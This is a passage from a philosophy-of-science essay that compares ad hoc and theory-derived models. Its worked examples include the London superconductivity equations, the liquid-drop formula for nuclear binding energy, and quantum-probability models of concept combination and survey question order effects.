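Cartwright and colleagues thought that a theory-driven physicist could have repaired the old equation either by adding a correction that the theory gave some reason to expect or by revising a physical assumption in the derivation. The Londons instead kept the solutions that agreed with Meissner's result and discarded the rest.

Steven French, James Ladyman and several collaborators have disputed this in a long series of papers. They point out that the Londons needed Maxwell's equations to reach their own, and that the old and new models share the equation for how the current changes. They also think an analogy guided the brothers. Physicists had compared superconductors to ferromagnets such as iron, which can stay magnetised after an applied field is removed. In this account, Meissner's experiment suggested comparing them instead to diamagnets,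 which weakly oppose an applied field. The Londons could then borrow from the theory of diamagnets.

Potters argues that both sides have the history wrong. The experiment was too uncertain to establish much alone, and an early attempt to repeat it was inconclusive. The Londons also relied on Cornelius Gorter and Hendrik Casimir, who had shown that thermodynamics applies neatly to the transition if the field inside is zero. The Londons drew the comparison with diamagnets only at the end of the 1935 paper, as a programme for further research. Gorter instead concluded from the same evidence that a superconductor is both a perfect conductor and a perfect diamagnet. He later recalled that some physicists in Holland had seen the Londons' work as little more than fixing a constant in the older theory.

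The two sides mostly agree about the mathematics. Maxwell's equations greatly restricted what the Londons could write down, but did not require the constant quantity to be zero. Whether this counts as deriving the model from theory depends on how strictly one defines "deriving". Advocates of local models also care about derivation. Suárez and Cartwright (2007), in *Theories*, defend their reading of the London case but say that the failure of models to derive from theory "should be lamented".

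### The nucleus as a drop of liquid

The binding energy of an atomic nucleus is the energy needed to pull all its protons and neutrons apart. Lecture notes from the University of Southampton explain that physicists cannot derive a formula for it as they can for atoms held together by electric forces, because they understand the strong nuclear force much less well. In 1935 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker published a formula that treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid:

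B = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃Z²/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A ± a₅/√A.

Z is the number of protons, N the number of neutrons, and A their total. The last term is positive if Z and N are both even, negative if both are odd, and zero otherwise. The table uses one common set of fitted coefficients (15.75, 17.8, 0.711, 23.7 and 11.18) and gives energies in millions of electronvolts (MeV).

| Term | Reason for including it | Iron-56 | Helium-4 |
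|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Each particle attracts its neighbours | +882.0 | +63.0 |
| Surface | Particles at the surface have fewer neighbours | −260.5 | −44.9 |
| Electric | Protons repel each other | −125.6 | −1.8 |
| Asymmetry | Unequal numbers of protons and neutrons bind less tightly | −6.8 | 0 |
| Pairing | Even numbers bind more tightly | +1.5 | +5.6 |
| Total | | 490.6 | 21.9 |
| Measured | | 492.3 | 28.3 |

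Nave, in *Liquid Drop Model of Nucleus*, calls the formula "an empirically refined form" of the drop model. The volume and surface terms come from the comparison with a liquid. The asymmetry and pairing terms reflect the Pauli principle, the quantum rule that identical particles cannot share a state. Physicists fit the coefficients to measured masses, but they can also calculate a₃ from electrostatics. Treating the nucleus as a uniformly charged ball gives about 0.72, close to the fitted 0.711.

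When Weizsäcker published the formula, nobody knew that a heavy nucleus could split in two. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used the drop model to explain fission soon after its discovery at the end of 1938. With the coefficients above, splitting uranium-236 into equal halves takes 177 MeV to create the extra surface but releases 360 MeV of electric energy. After a small pairing correction, the net release is about 185 MeV. The actual figure is around 200 MeV, some of which is released later as the fragments decay. The prediction is use-novel because the coefficients come from nuclear masses, not from any measurement of fission.

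The model also explains why uranium does not fall apart. A slight stretch increases a drop's surface energy and reduces its electric energy. Ohio University's *Quick notes on Liquid Drop Model* shows that the drop no longer resists stretching once its electric energy is at least twice its surface energy. With the coefficients above, this happens when Z²/A reaches about 50. For uranium-236 it is 36, so the nucleus still resists stretching and needs extra energy to split.

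### Accurate models without a secure derivation

In *Theories Without Models*, Antoniou and Thébault (2024) argue that the derivation of models from theory is insecure even in quantum electrodynamics, where the models seem to follow plainly from the theory. Physicists can rarely solve the equations exactly, so they approximate. This is harmless if they can show the error is small. In the textbook model of a pendulum, for example, they replace the sine of the angle with the angle itself, which is wrong by only 0.5% at 10 degrees.

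In quantum electrodynamics, a prediction is a sum of terms containing higher and higher powers of the strength of the interaction. Physicists calculate the first few terms and stop. For the electron's magnetism they have reached the fifth, which involves 12,672 diagrams, and the result agrees extremely well with experiment. But the full series probably does not add up to anything finite. A simpler series that behaves this way is

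1 − 0.1 + 0.02 − 0.006 + 0.0024 − …,

where the terms after the first have size n!/10ⁿ. The first five add up to 0.9164, close to the 0.9156 that the series approximates. Later the terms start to grow, and when n is 30 the term is about 265. Different functions can also have exactly the same series, so the terms alone may not determine the theory's prediction. A method called Borel summation can settle this for some series, but physicists do not expect it to work for quantum electrodynamics.

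Many of the individual terms are also infinite until physicists leave out contributions from energies above some very high cutoff. They then use a measured value of the interaction strength so that the result doesn't depend on where they set the cutoff. To justify this fully, they would have to show that the theory behaves well at arbitrarily high energies, and the available calculations suggest that it does not.

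If any approximation were acceptable, someone could make almost any theory match the data with ad hoc mathematical changes. Antoniou and Thébault therefore want either a way to separate well-motivated steps from arbitrary ones or a justification from another theory, perhaps one of quantum gravity. Neither solution is complete. Still, the models of quantum electrodynamics are not ad hoc in the way Balmer's formula was, because physicists calculate new processes with the same rules and the same measured constants. Antoniou and Thébault's argument shows that a prescription can work extremely well without a secure derivation, but not that scientists can do without a prescription.

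### What a local model has to offer

Psychologists have less hope than physicists of deriving a model securely from theory. In 2013 Emmanuel Pothos and Jerome Busemeyer proposed quantum probability as a general framework for models of human judgement. One commentary on their article argued that, for a subject this complex, an ad hoc model may be preferable to a principled framework that predicts less well.

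This view is right for the situations the ad hoc model covers, provided the model predicts new data better and doesn't just fit existing data more closely. Suppose researchers have a separate model for each of five judgement tasks, and each is typically off by 3 percentage points on new participants. A general framework is off by 8 points on all five. The separate models are the better choice for anyone who only cares about those tasks. But the framework also offers at least a rough prediction for a sixth task, where the separate models may offer none.

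A useful local model also has to do more than fit the data. Suárez required it to convey some knowledge of the particular phenomenon, which could then help fill in a general theory. The fourth-degree curve through five noisy readings conveys no such knowledge, but the drop model does, because physicists can check its electric term separately and use its surface term to think about fission. Prediction alone is a less demanding test, since Balmer's formula predicted new lines before anyone knew what its constant meant.

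Defenders of local models can partly make up for a missing prescription by stating where a model applies. According to the Southampton notes, Weizsäcker's formula works well for most nuclei with more than 20 particles. Helium-4 has four, and the formula underestimates its binding energy by 22%, because a nucleus that small has no real interior and so doesn't behave like a drop. Knowing this, a physicist would be wary of using the formula for other tiny nuclei even before measuring them. But knowing where the formula fails doesn't help the physicist calculate helium's binding energy.

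Most models lie between ad hoc and derived. The MIT bag model, for example, describes a proton as three quarks moving freely inside a rigid sphere. Frigg explains that physicists introduced it because quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks, was too complicated to apply to the proton directly. The theory gave them reason to think the quarks stay together, but they had to postulate the sphere. With the sphere, they could calculate the proton's radius and energy.

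A model can also move along this range without changing. In 1936 the physicist A. H. Wilson called the Londons' work the most promising approach to superconductivity, but complained that it was "purely formal" and needed a derivation from the behaviour of electrons. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published a quantum theory of superconductivity from which the Londons' equation follows as an approximation under suitable conditions.

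## The view that a general theory ought to fit all the data

Diederik Aerts, Sandro Sozzo and their colleagues in Brussels hope to derive every model of human judgement from the same principles, rather than build a separate model for each kind of judgement. The group has described judgement with the mathematics of quantum theory since the 1990s. They think psychologists who distrust a general theory because it fits all the data are mistaking it for an ad hoc model.

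Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Human Decision-making*, use two survey questions to explain the appeal of quantum theory. If 21 out of 100 people say that they smoke, each of them was already a smoker before anyone asked. If 31 out of 100 say that they favour nuclear energy, some of them probably had no opinion until they heard the question. The group argues that ordinary (classical) probability describes ignorance about facts that already exist, whereas quantum probability can also describe answers that the question helps to create. The group does not claim that the brain works by quantum physics.

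### How the models work

In 1988 the psychologist James Hampton published experiments in which people judged whether items belonged to each of two concepts and to a combination of them. About 70% counted an ashtray as a home furnishing and 30% counted it as furniture, but only 25% said that it belonged to "home furnishings or furniture". Classical probability requires the last figure to be at least 70%, because anything that is a home furnishing is also a home furnishing or a piece of furniture.

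In quantum theory, an object's state is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow of length 1. A yes-or-no question corresponds to a projection, which turns the arrow into its shadow on the directions that stand for "yes". By the Born rule, the probability of "yes" is the square of the shadow's length. For example, an arrow at 30° to a single "yes" direction casts a shadow about 0.87 long, so the probability is 0.75.

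In the Brussels models the arrow represents a concept, and the question might be whether an ashtray belongs to it. To combine concepts A and B, the group takes two arrows at right angles, adds them, and divides by √2 so that the new arrow also has length 1. Squaring its shadow gives

P(A or B) = ½[P(A) + P(B)] + √(P(A) P(B)) cos θ.

(If P(A) and P(B) add up to more than 1, the square root contains 1 − P(A) and 1 − P(B) instead.) The last part is the interference term. Light that passes through two narrow slits produces a similar term, because the waves reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. The angle θ measures how far out of step the waves are. For the ashtray, the average of 70% and 30% is 50%, and an angle of 123.06° lowers this to 25%.

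The fit is perfect because θ is a free parameter. By changing it, the group could have fitted any result from 4% to 96%, whereas classical probability allows only 70% to 100%.

Even so, this simple model cannot fit everything. In one set of answers about a borderline case, 1% of people agreed that a man was tall, 95% agreed that he was not tall, and 15% agreed that he was "tall and not tall". The simple model uses the same formula for "and" as for "or", and here it can only give values from 38% to 58%. The group therefore added a second component, in which people apply logic. In its simplest version, people multiply the two probabilities, which gives about 1%. A mixture of roughly three parts logic to one part interference then gives 15%. The combined structure is called a Fock space. The group thinks that people partly reason logically about the two concepts and partly treat the combination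 as a new concept with its own meaning.

The share of each component is another free parameter. *General Quantum Modeling of Combining Concepts* (2007) lists three adjustable quantities for each item in Hampton's experiment on "or", with values chosen to fit the data. It then uses the fits to infer how people were thinking, concluding, for example, that participants did not treat "house furnishings or furniture" as a new concept when they judged shelves, but partly did so when they judged a wall mirror. These conclusions have only what Worrall calls conditional support, because they assume the theory.

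### The tailor's argument

Aerts and Sozzo agree with the critics that psychologists are right to be suspicious of ad hoc models, which are made for one situation and then fitted to other data by adding parameters or stretching the existing ones. They argue that a theory is different because its rules, mathematics and permitted procedures do not depend on any particular situation. It also contains a prescription for making models of new situations.

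Their analogy is a tailor who can dress men, women, children and old people by adjusting lengths and sizes. Each garment is a model, and the tailor's general knowledge of how to make clothes is the theory. It would be odd to think less of the tailor because every customer's clothes fit.

Aerts and Sozzo use the same distinction to explain why the two sciences seem to disagree about perfect fits. They observe that people intuitively tend to assume that a model from psychology is ad hoc, so its ability to fit everything looks suspicious, whereas they assume that a model from physics has a theory behind it, so the same ability seems to confirm the theory. *Generalizing Prototype Theory* (Aerts, Broekaert and colleagues, 2016) repeated the argument a year later but attributed the suspicion to "empirically-based disciplines" in general.

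In *On the Foundations of the Brussels Operational-Realistic Approach to Cognition*, Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sozzo (2018) answer the complaint about free parameters by holding each of their models to two conditions. The model must follow the logic of their general theory, and any other experiment that someone might perform on the same concept must be possible to model in the same way. They call the second condition a severe constraint.

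How severe the test is depends on what carries over from one experiment to the next. If the same arrow has to account for all the experiments, a few of them will determine it, and the theory can fail on the rest. But Aerts and colleagues write that their approach gives the theory the freedom it needs to model "all possible data from all possible experiments". A theory that could literally do this would exclude nothing, so its fits would be worthless as evidence. Newton's mechanics fits the motions of a great many bodies, but not every motion someone might invent.

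In their 2016 paper, Aerts and colleagues concede that most quantum models of cognition could not yet predict much. They explain that a model derived from a theory generally needs more data than an ad hoc model before it can predict, because it has to be able to represent every experiment on the same concept. They proposed that, until more data were available, quantum models be judged instead by whether they could fit data that no classical model can. Their explanation may be true of their own theory, but it is not true of theories in general. Bohr, for example, calculated the lines of ionised helium without needing any measurements of it.

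### Twenty-four fruits and vegetables

The main example in the 2016 paper comes from Hampton's data on "fruits or vegetables". Participants had rated how well 24 items belonged to Fruits, to Vegetables and to the combination. Aerts and colleagues rescaled the ratings so that each of the three lists added up to 1, then treated each number as the probability that someone would choose that item as the best example. Nobody had run an experiment asking people to make that choice, but Aerts and colleagues expected the results to be similar.

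An almond scores 0.0359 for Fruits and 0.0133 for Vegetables, which average 0.0246. Its score for the combination is 0.0269, so the interference term must be the remaining 0.0023, which requires an angle of 84.0°. The group calculated an angle for every other item in the same way. The arrows for Fruits and Vegetables also had to be at right angles, so the group chose the sign of each angle to achieve this and adjusted one further number, for the tomato.

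The model thus has 24 angles to reproduce 24 scores. It would still have failed if any score had been outside the range allowed for its item. The last column of the table gives this range for four of the items.

| Item | Fruits | Vegetables | Fruits or Vegetables | Scores the model could fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almond | 0.0359 | 0.0133 | 0.0269 | 0.003 to 0.046 |
| Apple | 0.1184 | 0.0155 | 0.0688 | 0.024 to 0.110 |
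| Mushroom | 0.0140 | 0.0545 | 0.0604 | 0.007 to 0.062 |
| Broccoli | 0.0143 | 0.1284 | 0.0642 | 0.029 to 0.114 |

The mushroom came close to refuting the model, but most items were well within their allowed ranges. The ranges are real but loose constraints, and they do little to predict the rating of a twenty-fifth item. To learn how people would rate a carrot as a "fruit or vegetable", a researcher would have to ask them, and could then calculate the carrot's angle. Balmer's formula had the same limitation with oxygen.

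The group also drew the result as an interference pattern. They placed the 24 items on a flat map, with Fruits as a bright spot centred on the apple and Vegetables as another centred on broccoli. To make the two spots interfere correctly, they needed the angle at every point on the map. They used a polynomial in the two map coordinates and found its 24 coefficients by solving 24 equations.

This has the same problem as the fourth-degree curve through five points. One of the coefficients is 8,425, and the angle changes extremely quickly across the map. The apple and the broccoli are almost 11 units apart, but moving the apple just 0.01 units in one direction would change its angle from 88° to 171° and lower its score for the combination from 0.069 to about 0.025. A pear placed right next to the apple could therefore get almost any score the formula allows. Aerts and colleagues call the picture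 an "illustration" and say that other arrangements of the items would work too. It shows what they mean by interference between concepts, but it isn't evidence that concepts interfere.

### Four combinations that add up to 1.81

Aerts, Sozzo and Veloz (2015), in *A New Fundamental Evidence of Non-Classical Structure in the Combination of Natural Concepts*, found a pattern that is harder to produce by adjusting angles. They asked 40 colleagues and friends about four pairs of concepts, with 24 items for each pair. For the pair Pets and Farmyard Animals, participants judged whether each item belonged to "pets and farmyard animals", "pets and not farmyard animals", "not pets and farmyard animals", and "not pets and not farmyard animals".

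By classical logic, everything belongs to exactly one of these combinations, so the four proportions should add up to 1. For a goldfish, the first two were 0.43 and 0.91, which already add up to 1.34. The average total for all the items was 1.81, with a standard deviation of 0.13, and it was similar for all four pairs of concepts.

The 2016 paper uses this to make predictions. A researcher measures three of the proportions for a new item and subtracts them from 1.81 to get the fourth. There is no angle to adjust, so the prediction can be wrong. Judging by the standard deviation, it would typically miss by about 0.13. It would have missed by 0.35 for the field mouse, whose total was only 1.46. These predictions are still far better than those of the classical rule, which would require a negative proportion for the goldfish.

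The theory did not supply the number 1.81. The group got it by averaging the data. What the theory supplies, with some help, is the number 2. In the pure quantum case, where logic plays no part, the proportion for each combination is the average of the proportions for its two halves, plus an interference term. The four averages add up to

P(A) + P(not A) + P(B) + P(not B),

which is 2 if each concept and its negation add up to 1. Aerts and Sozzo assume that the four interference terms cancel, because they see no reason to expect more positive ones than negative ones. Without that assumption, the pure quantum total could be anything from 1 to 3.

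The group explains the measured total as a mixture of logic, which gives 1, and the pure quantum case, which gives 2. If the mixture is the same for all four combinations, a total of 1.81 means a quantum share of 81%. But a total of 1.3 would have fit equally well, with a share of 30%. Because the share is a free parameter, Aerts and colleagues go too far when they write in 2018 that their model "correctly predicts" the constant.

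The result gives the quantum model some support, because the group's earlier models already contained the averages, so it did not invent them to explain these totals. Aerts, Sozzo and Veloz (2015), in *Quantum Structure of Negation and Conjunction in Human Thought*, describe both the stable pattern and its closeness to the pure quantum value as surprises. However, a psychologist who assumed that people simply average their judgements of the two halves would also expect a total of 2, without any vectors or angles. Interference distinguishes the quantum model from plain averaging, and the group reaches 2 by assuming that the interference cancels out.

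The group's evidence that the total is constant is also weaker than it looks. They sorted the totals from smallest to largest and fitted a straight line, which rose by only 0.004 per item, but that adds up to almost 0.4 over 96 items. They also report four related quantities, such as the difference between the proportion for "pets" and the sum of the two combinations that include pets. The pure quantum value of each is −0.5, and the measured averages were between −0.33 and −0.43. If the proportions for a concept and its negation add up to about 1, a total of 1.81 forces the four quantities to average about −0.4, so they are not four independent confirmations.

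The 2016 paper says that experiments confirm the quantum prediction over the classical one, but the value 1.81 came from those same experiments. A better test would be to keep 1.81 fixed and ask new participants about new pairs of concepts. Balmer's formula passed this kind of test.

### Clothes that could fail to fit

Suppose the tailor measures every part of every customer. The clothes will always fit, so we learn nothing about human bodies from the fit. Now suppose the tailor measures only height and chest, and calculates sleeve length from a rule. A sleeve can now be too long, so if the sleeves nearly always fit, we have learned that arm length depends on height and chest in roughly the way the rule describes.

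Aerts and colleagues come close to making this point when they remark that a tailor with enough data could predict a measurement nobody had taken. The 1.81 rule allows this kind of prediction, because three proportions determine the fourth. The 24 angles are more like measurements that the tailor took one by one.

The analogy with physics is incomplete. In Worrall's example of the sodium lamp, a physicist who knows the wavelength can calculate how far out of step the waves are for any pair of slits, but the Brussels group usually calculates the angle from the result that the angle is supposed to explain.

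An angle fitted to one combination could predict results for another if it carried over. The simple model represents "A and B" by the same arrow as "A or B", so with a single angle it would have to give an item the same proportion for both. An experiment could easily contradict that. The group instead fits one angle for "and" and another for "or". It does take the olive as a sign that people hardly distinguish the two words, because 65% of its own participants counted an olive as a "fruit and vegetable" and 80% of Hampton's counted it as a "fruit or vegetable". But Hampton's participants were different people, and only 10% of them had called an olive a vegetable, compared with 63% of the group's.

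### What the data have ruled out

The group's models fit some data that no classical model can fit, whatever values its parameters take. For example, if classical probability is right and people understand "or" in the usual way, the ashtray cannot score 25%. Fitting such data is a real achievement, and it gives the group a good reply to anyone who says that its models merely redescribe the data.

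The ashtray result counts against classical probability, but it does not show that quantum probability is right, because other departures from the classical rules might explain it too. People may average their judgements, for example, or read "home furnishings or furniture" as the name of a category that ashtrays do not seem to belong to. To support the quantum model in particular, the group would need results that the model fits and these other explanations do not.

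The other reply is that some of the group's own models have failed. Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sozzo (2024), in *From Quantum Cognition to Conceptuality Interpretation I*, recall that they once considered representing a concept by a whole set of directions instead of a single arrow. "A and B" would then consist of the directions that A and B share. A shadow on the shared directions can never be longer than a shadow on all the directions of A, so the proportion for "A and B" could never exceed the proportion for A. Hampton had found that 87% of people counted mint as a food and 81% as a plant, but 90% as a "food and plant". The model could not fit this result, and the group abandoned it.

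A similar thing happened with an experiment modelled on tests of entanglement, a quantum link between particles that can persist when they are far apart. The group asked 81 people to choose the best example of "the animal acts" from lists such as "the tiger growls", "the cat whinnies", "the tiger whinnies" and "the cat growls". For a certain combination of the results, the upper limit is 2 under classical rules and about 2.83 under quantum ones. Aerts and Sozzo report 2.42. In the usual quantum account of such tests, the choice between tiger and cat should not depend on which sounds are offered. But 86% chose a tiger when the sounds were growling and whinnying, and only 23% did when they were snorting and meowing, as one would expect given that tigers growl and cats meow. To fit these results, the group had to suppose that the measurements, as well as the concepts, were entangled.

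Aerts and Sozzo also acknowledge that some results from Hampton's experiments and their own do not fit even the Fock space model. They still think people form new concepts in those cases, but that describing the process will require more general mathematics. The group has also proposed an extended quantum model to deal with the effects of question order.

The individual models exclude some results, and the Brussels group deserves credit for saying where they fail. The broader theory is harder to test, because the group has usually responded to a failure by moving to a more flexible model. Known masses determined the size of Bohr's correction for helium, but the group had to estimate the share of logic in its model from the data.

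Aerts and Sozzo ask whether quantum cognition still builds ad hoc models with mathematics borrowed from physics. They believe their own models now come from a theory, probably a generalisation of quantum theory that nobody has yet worked out, but say a definite answer is not yet possible.

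## Tests of that view: quantum models of question order effects

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about his vice president, Al Gore. Half were asked about Clinton first, and the other half about Gore first. 50% said yes about Clinton when he came first, and 57% when he came second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points in answers to the first question and 3 points in answers to the second.

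Psychologists call this a question order effect. It offers the most direct test so far of whether quantum theory, as a framework for human judgement, rules out any results. An order effect alone does little to test the theory, because any theory in which one answer can influence the next allows one. But Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, showed that standard quantum models allow only order effects with a particular symmetry. The symmetry concerns mixed answers, yes about one man and no about the other. The table covers only people who answered yes to both questions or no to both.

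| Answers | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| All mixed answers | 22.1% | 22.5% |

Putting Gore first raised the share who trusted both men by about 7 points and lowered the share who trusted neither by almost the same amount. The share who trusted only one of them hardly changed. According to the quantum model, it should not change at all. Wang and Busemeyer call this prediction the QQ equality, for "quantum question".

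### Deriving the QQ equality

The model uses arrows and shadows as the Brussels models do, except that the arrow represents a person's beliefs. After an answer, the arrow turns to point along its shadow on the directions for that answer, and the next question acts on the turned arrow. The probability of two particular answers in a row is the squared length of the shadow that the first answer's shadow casts on the directions for the second answer.

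Let s be the original arrow, c its shadow on "yes to Clinton", g its shadow on "yes to Gore", and c′ the shadow of c on "yes to Gore". When the Clinton question comes first, "yes, then no" gives c − c′, which is c without the part that lies along "yes to Gore". For "no, then yes", removing c from s leaves s − c, whose shadow on "yes to Gore" is g − c′.

These two results are at right angles, because g − c′ lies along "yes to Gore" and c − c′ has no part in those directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the difference between them, and c′ cancels out of that difference:

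probability of mixed answers = |c − g|².

This is the squared distance between the tips of the two shadows. If the Gore question comes first, the same steps give |g − c|², which is the same number.

Wang and Busemeyer illustrate the model with an arrow in two dimensions, where "yes to Clinton" and "yes to Gore" are 45° apart. In their example, 70% say yes to Clinton and 96% say yes to Gore when that question comes first, and 50% say yes to either when it comes second. These order effects are large, yet in both orders half of the respondents say yes to one and no to the other.

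The equality is a parameter-free prediction because its derivation doesn't depend on the lengths of the shadows, the angles between them or the number of dimensions. The Brussels group, by contrast, could choose an angle θ to match each result. Because the equality holds for each person, it also holds for a crowd of people with different beliefs, as long as the pollster assigns the two orders at random. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) confirms that it holds in every model that treats answers as projections. The derivation does assume that nothing affects a person's beliefs between the questions except answering the first one.

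### Seventy surveys

Chance would typically make the two shares of mixed answers in the Clinton and Gore poll differ by about 3 points, so the difference of 0.3 points was partly luck. Wang and Busemeyer found similar agreement in a 1995 poll about the honesty of Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, with 40.3% and 40.6% mixed answers, and in a 1996 poll about hostility between white and black Americans, with 17.9% and 19.8%. In their own two laboratory experiments, the shares differed by 7.6 and 4.3 points. They counted these results as agreement too, but each experiment had only 224 usable participants, too few to detect a moderate failure of the prediction.

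The equality failed badly in a 1999 poll that asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. In one order, 34% of people gave mixed answers, compared with 19% in the other, a gap more than five times the typical chance error. Wang and Busemeyer say their model predicts this failure. Before each question, Gallup reminded people why that player was ineligible, so they learned something new between the questions.

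That is a reasonable excuse, because the derivation assumes there are no such reminders. But they offered it after the poll was published, and it doesn't turn the failure into a success. The excuse can be tested, though, because it implies that the equality should hold if a pollster asks about the same two players without the reminders.

A year later, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) published a much larger test in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. They checked the equality in 70 national surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 participants, and reported strong support for it. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016) list the surveys in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*. Pew Research Center ran 66 of them between 2001 and 2011, and the other four were Gallup polls. The list does not include the Rose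 and Jackson poll.

Each survey alone was a fairly loose test. With 741 people, the median in Boyer-Kassem and colleagues' data, the two shares could differ by about 6 percentage points before the usual statistical test rejected the equality. Passing 70 such tests is much harder. However, 26 of the surveys asked the same two questions, about the president's performance and the state of the country, and another 15 asked about the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress, so there were fewer than 70 independent tests.

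Still, this is the kind of evidence that Roberts and Pashler wanted. The surveys could have produced results that the model could not fit with any choice of parameters.

### Can classical models explain the same pattern?

Wang and Busemeyer argued that the usual classical models do not predict the equality. In a Bayesian model, "yes to Clinton and yes to Gore" is the same event in either order, so there is no order effect. A modeller can add the order of the questions as a further event, but the model then allows any result and only redescribes the data. Markov models, in which each answer moves a person from one mental state to another, do allow order effects, but they do not require the equality to hold.

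The 2014 paper contained a challenge to other researchers to find a classical explanation. Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder responded in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* with a class of "repeat-choice" models. In a simple version, everyone has a settled opinion of both men, but each person has a one-in-three chance of answering the second question by repeating their first answer. Someone who trusts only one of the men will then give mixed answers two times out of three, whichever question comes first, so the share of mixed answers can't depend on the order.

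The order still matters, because a repeater who trusts only Gore says no twice if Clinton comes first and yes twice if Gore comes first. Suppose 47% of people trust both men, 28% only Gore, 5% only Clinton and 20% neither. With Clinton first, the model gives 49% saying yes to both questions and 29% saying no to both. With Gore first, it gives 56% and 22%. In both orders, 22% say yes to one and no to the other. The model uses no quantum theory, and all of these figures are within about half a percentage point of the poll results.

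This simple version can only explain ratings that move toward each other. In the Gingrich and Dole poll the two ratings moved further apart, and in the poll on racial hostility both went up. The first result could occur if some people deliberately contrast the two politicians, and the mixed answers would still balance if they did so equally often in both orders. To make both ratings rise, we could assume that people repeat a "yes" more often than a "no", but that would generally break the equality. The quantum model explains all three polls with one rule, which is an advantage over this version of the classical model.

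*Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, 2014) points out that many other mathematical rules have the symmetry that the equality requires, so satisfying the equality does not prove that judgement follows quantum rules. *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2013) agrees that satisfying it does not require quantum notions. It also objects that polls are changeable, since in October 1997 Gallup twice found Clinton ahead of Gore on honesty. This objection is weaker because, although opinion may well have moved in a month, the two halves of the September sample answered at the same time.

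### The simplest models fail

In the simplest quantum models, each answer has a single direction, as in the two-dimensional example. Anyone who says yes to Clinton ends up with an arrow in the "yes to Clinton" direction, whatever they believed before. The probability that they then say yes to Gore depends only on the angle between the two "yes" directions, which is the same whichever question comes first. The same angle separates the two "no" directions. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues used this to derive what they call the Grand Reciprocity equations, which require all four percentages in the next table to be equal.

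| First answer | Same answer about the other man |
|---|---|
| Yes to Clinton | 92% |
| Yes to Gore | 74% |
| No to Clinton | 62% |
| No to Gore | 89% |

The figures come from the 1997 poll, so the same data that satisfy the QQ equality almost perfectly strongly contradict the simplest models. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested the 70 surveys and Wang and Busemeyer's two experiments. Although they used a cautious statistical test, 65 of the 72 data sets violated the equations. The other seven showed no detectable order effect, so an ordinary classical model could account for them.

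The Grand Reciprocity equations no longer apply if a modeller gives each answer several dimensions instead of one, because two people who say yes to Clinton can then end up with different arrows. Wang and Busemeyer had allowed any number of dimensions from the start and used two only for illustration, so this option was not invented to rescue the model after it failed. The QQ equality still holds with the extra dimensions.

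But the extra dimensions remove one way to test the model. Wang and Busemeyer had pointed out that with three questions, A, B and C, a two-dimensional model can predict how similar A and C are from the similarity of A to B and of B to C, and they called this a strong test. Most of the data have now ruled out the two-dimensional model, and in more dimensions those two similarities no longer determine the third.

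Boyer-Kassem and colleagues therefore want modellers to say what the added dimensions represent, and warn that the dimensions will otherwise look ad hoc. So far, adding dimensions has mainly removed a constraint. In physics, several directions can share one measured value because of a symmetry, and an experimenter can often separate them, for example with a magnetic field. A psychologist would need something similar, perhaps more specific questions that divide "yes, Clinton is honest" into its elementary parts.

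### Linda the bank teller

One explanation of the conjunction fallacy also uses quantum models of order effects. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who sounds like a feminist, and many people judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. In this explanation, people who judge the combination think about "feminist" first. Suppose the arrow for their beliefs is 80° from "bank teller", with "feminist" halfway between. The probability of "bank teller" is 3%, but the probability of "feminist, then bank teller" is 34%, because judging "feminist" first turns the arrow halfway towards "bank teller".

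If this is right, asking people whether Linda is a feminist should change how they then answer whether she is a bank teller, and the answers should satisfy the QQ equality. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested the models experimentally, including on the equality, and stated their conclusion in the title of their 2016 paper, *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*.

Other evidence is more favorable to the quantum explanation. The Psychonomic Society's *Disentangling our inner Schrödinger* describes a study by James Yearsley and Jennifer Trueblood in which people judged a politician's chances of winning a nomination after learning of a win and a loss. They gave higher chances when they heard about the win last, and most of them also committed the conjunction fallacy. The quantum explanation requires order effects and the fallacy to occur together, as they did here. However,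 people often give extra weight to the latest news, and many other theories allow for this.

### Asking about Clinton again

Suppose Gallup had asked about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again. Most people would presumably repeat their first answer. But in the two-dimensional example, someone who says yes to Clinton the first time has only a 50% chance of saying yes again, because answering the Gore question has turned the arrow away from "yes to Clinton".

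Khrennikov, Busemeyer and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. In a standard quantum model, people can be certain to repeat their answer after an intervening question only if the two questions "commute", meaning that taking the shadows in either order gives the same result. Questions that commute can't produce an order effect. They also considered POVMs, a more flexible kind of quantum measurement in which answers don't have to correspond to exact shadows. POVMs don't solve the problem, because a POVM that guarantees the same answer when a question is immediately repeated must be an ordinary measurement.

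The proof is secure, but Khrennikov and colleagues only expected the claim about people to hold. They called it "almost certain" and acknowledged that they knew of no systematic experiment testing it. They added that some classical theories of choice also struggle to explain why people repeat themselves.

Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, responded by running the experiment. They asked 325 people about one issue, then a second, then the first again, using 12 sets of issues that had already shown order effects. The theory predicts that the second question will make some people change their answer to the first, and they reported that the results supported this prediction.

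This was a good response because it treated an awkward consequence of the theory as a prediction and tested it. But people also change their answers through carelessness, so the experiment is informative only to the extent that they do so more often after an intervening question than when the same question is simply repeated.

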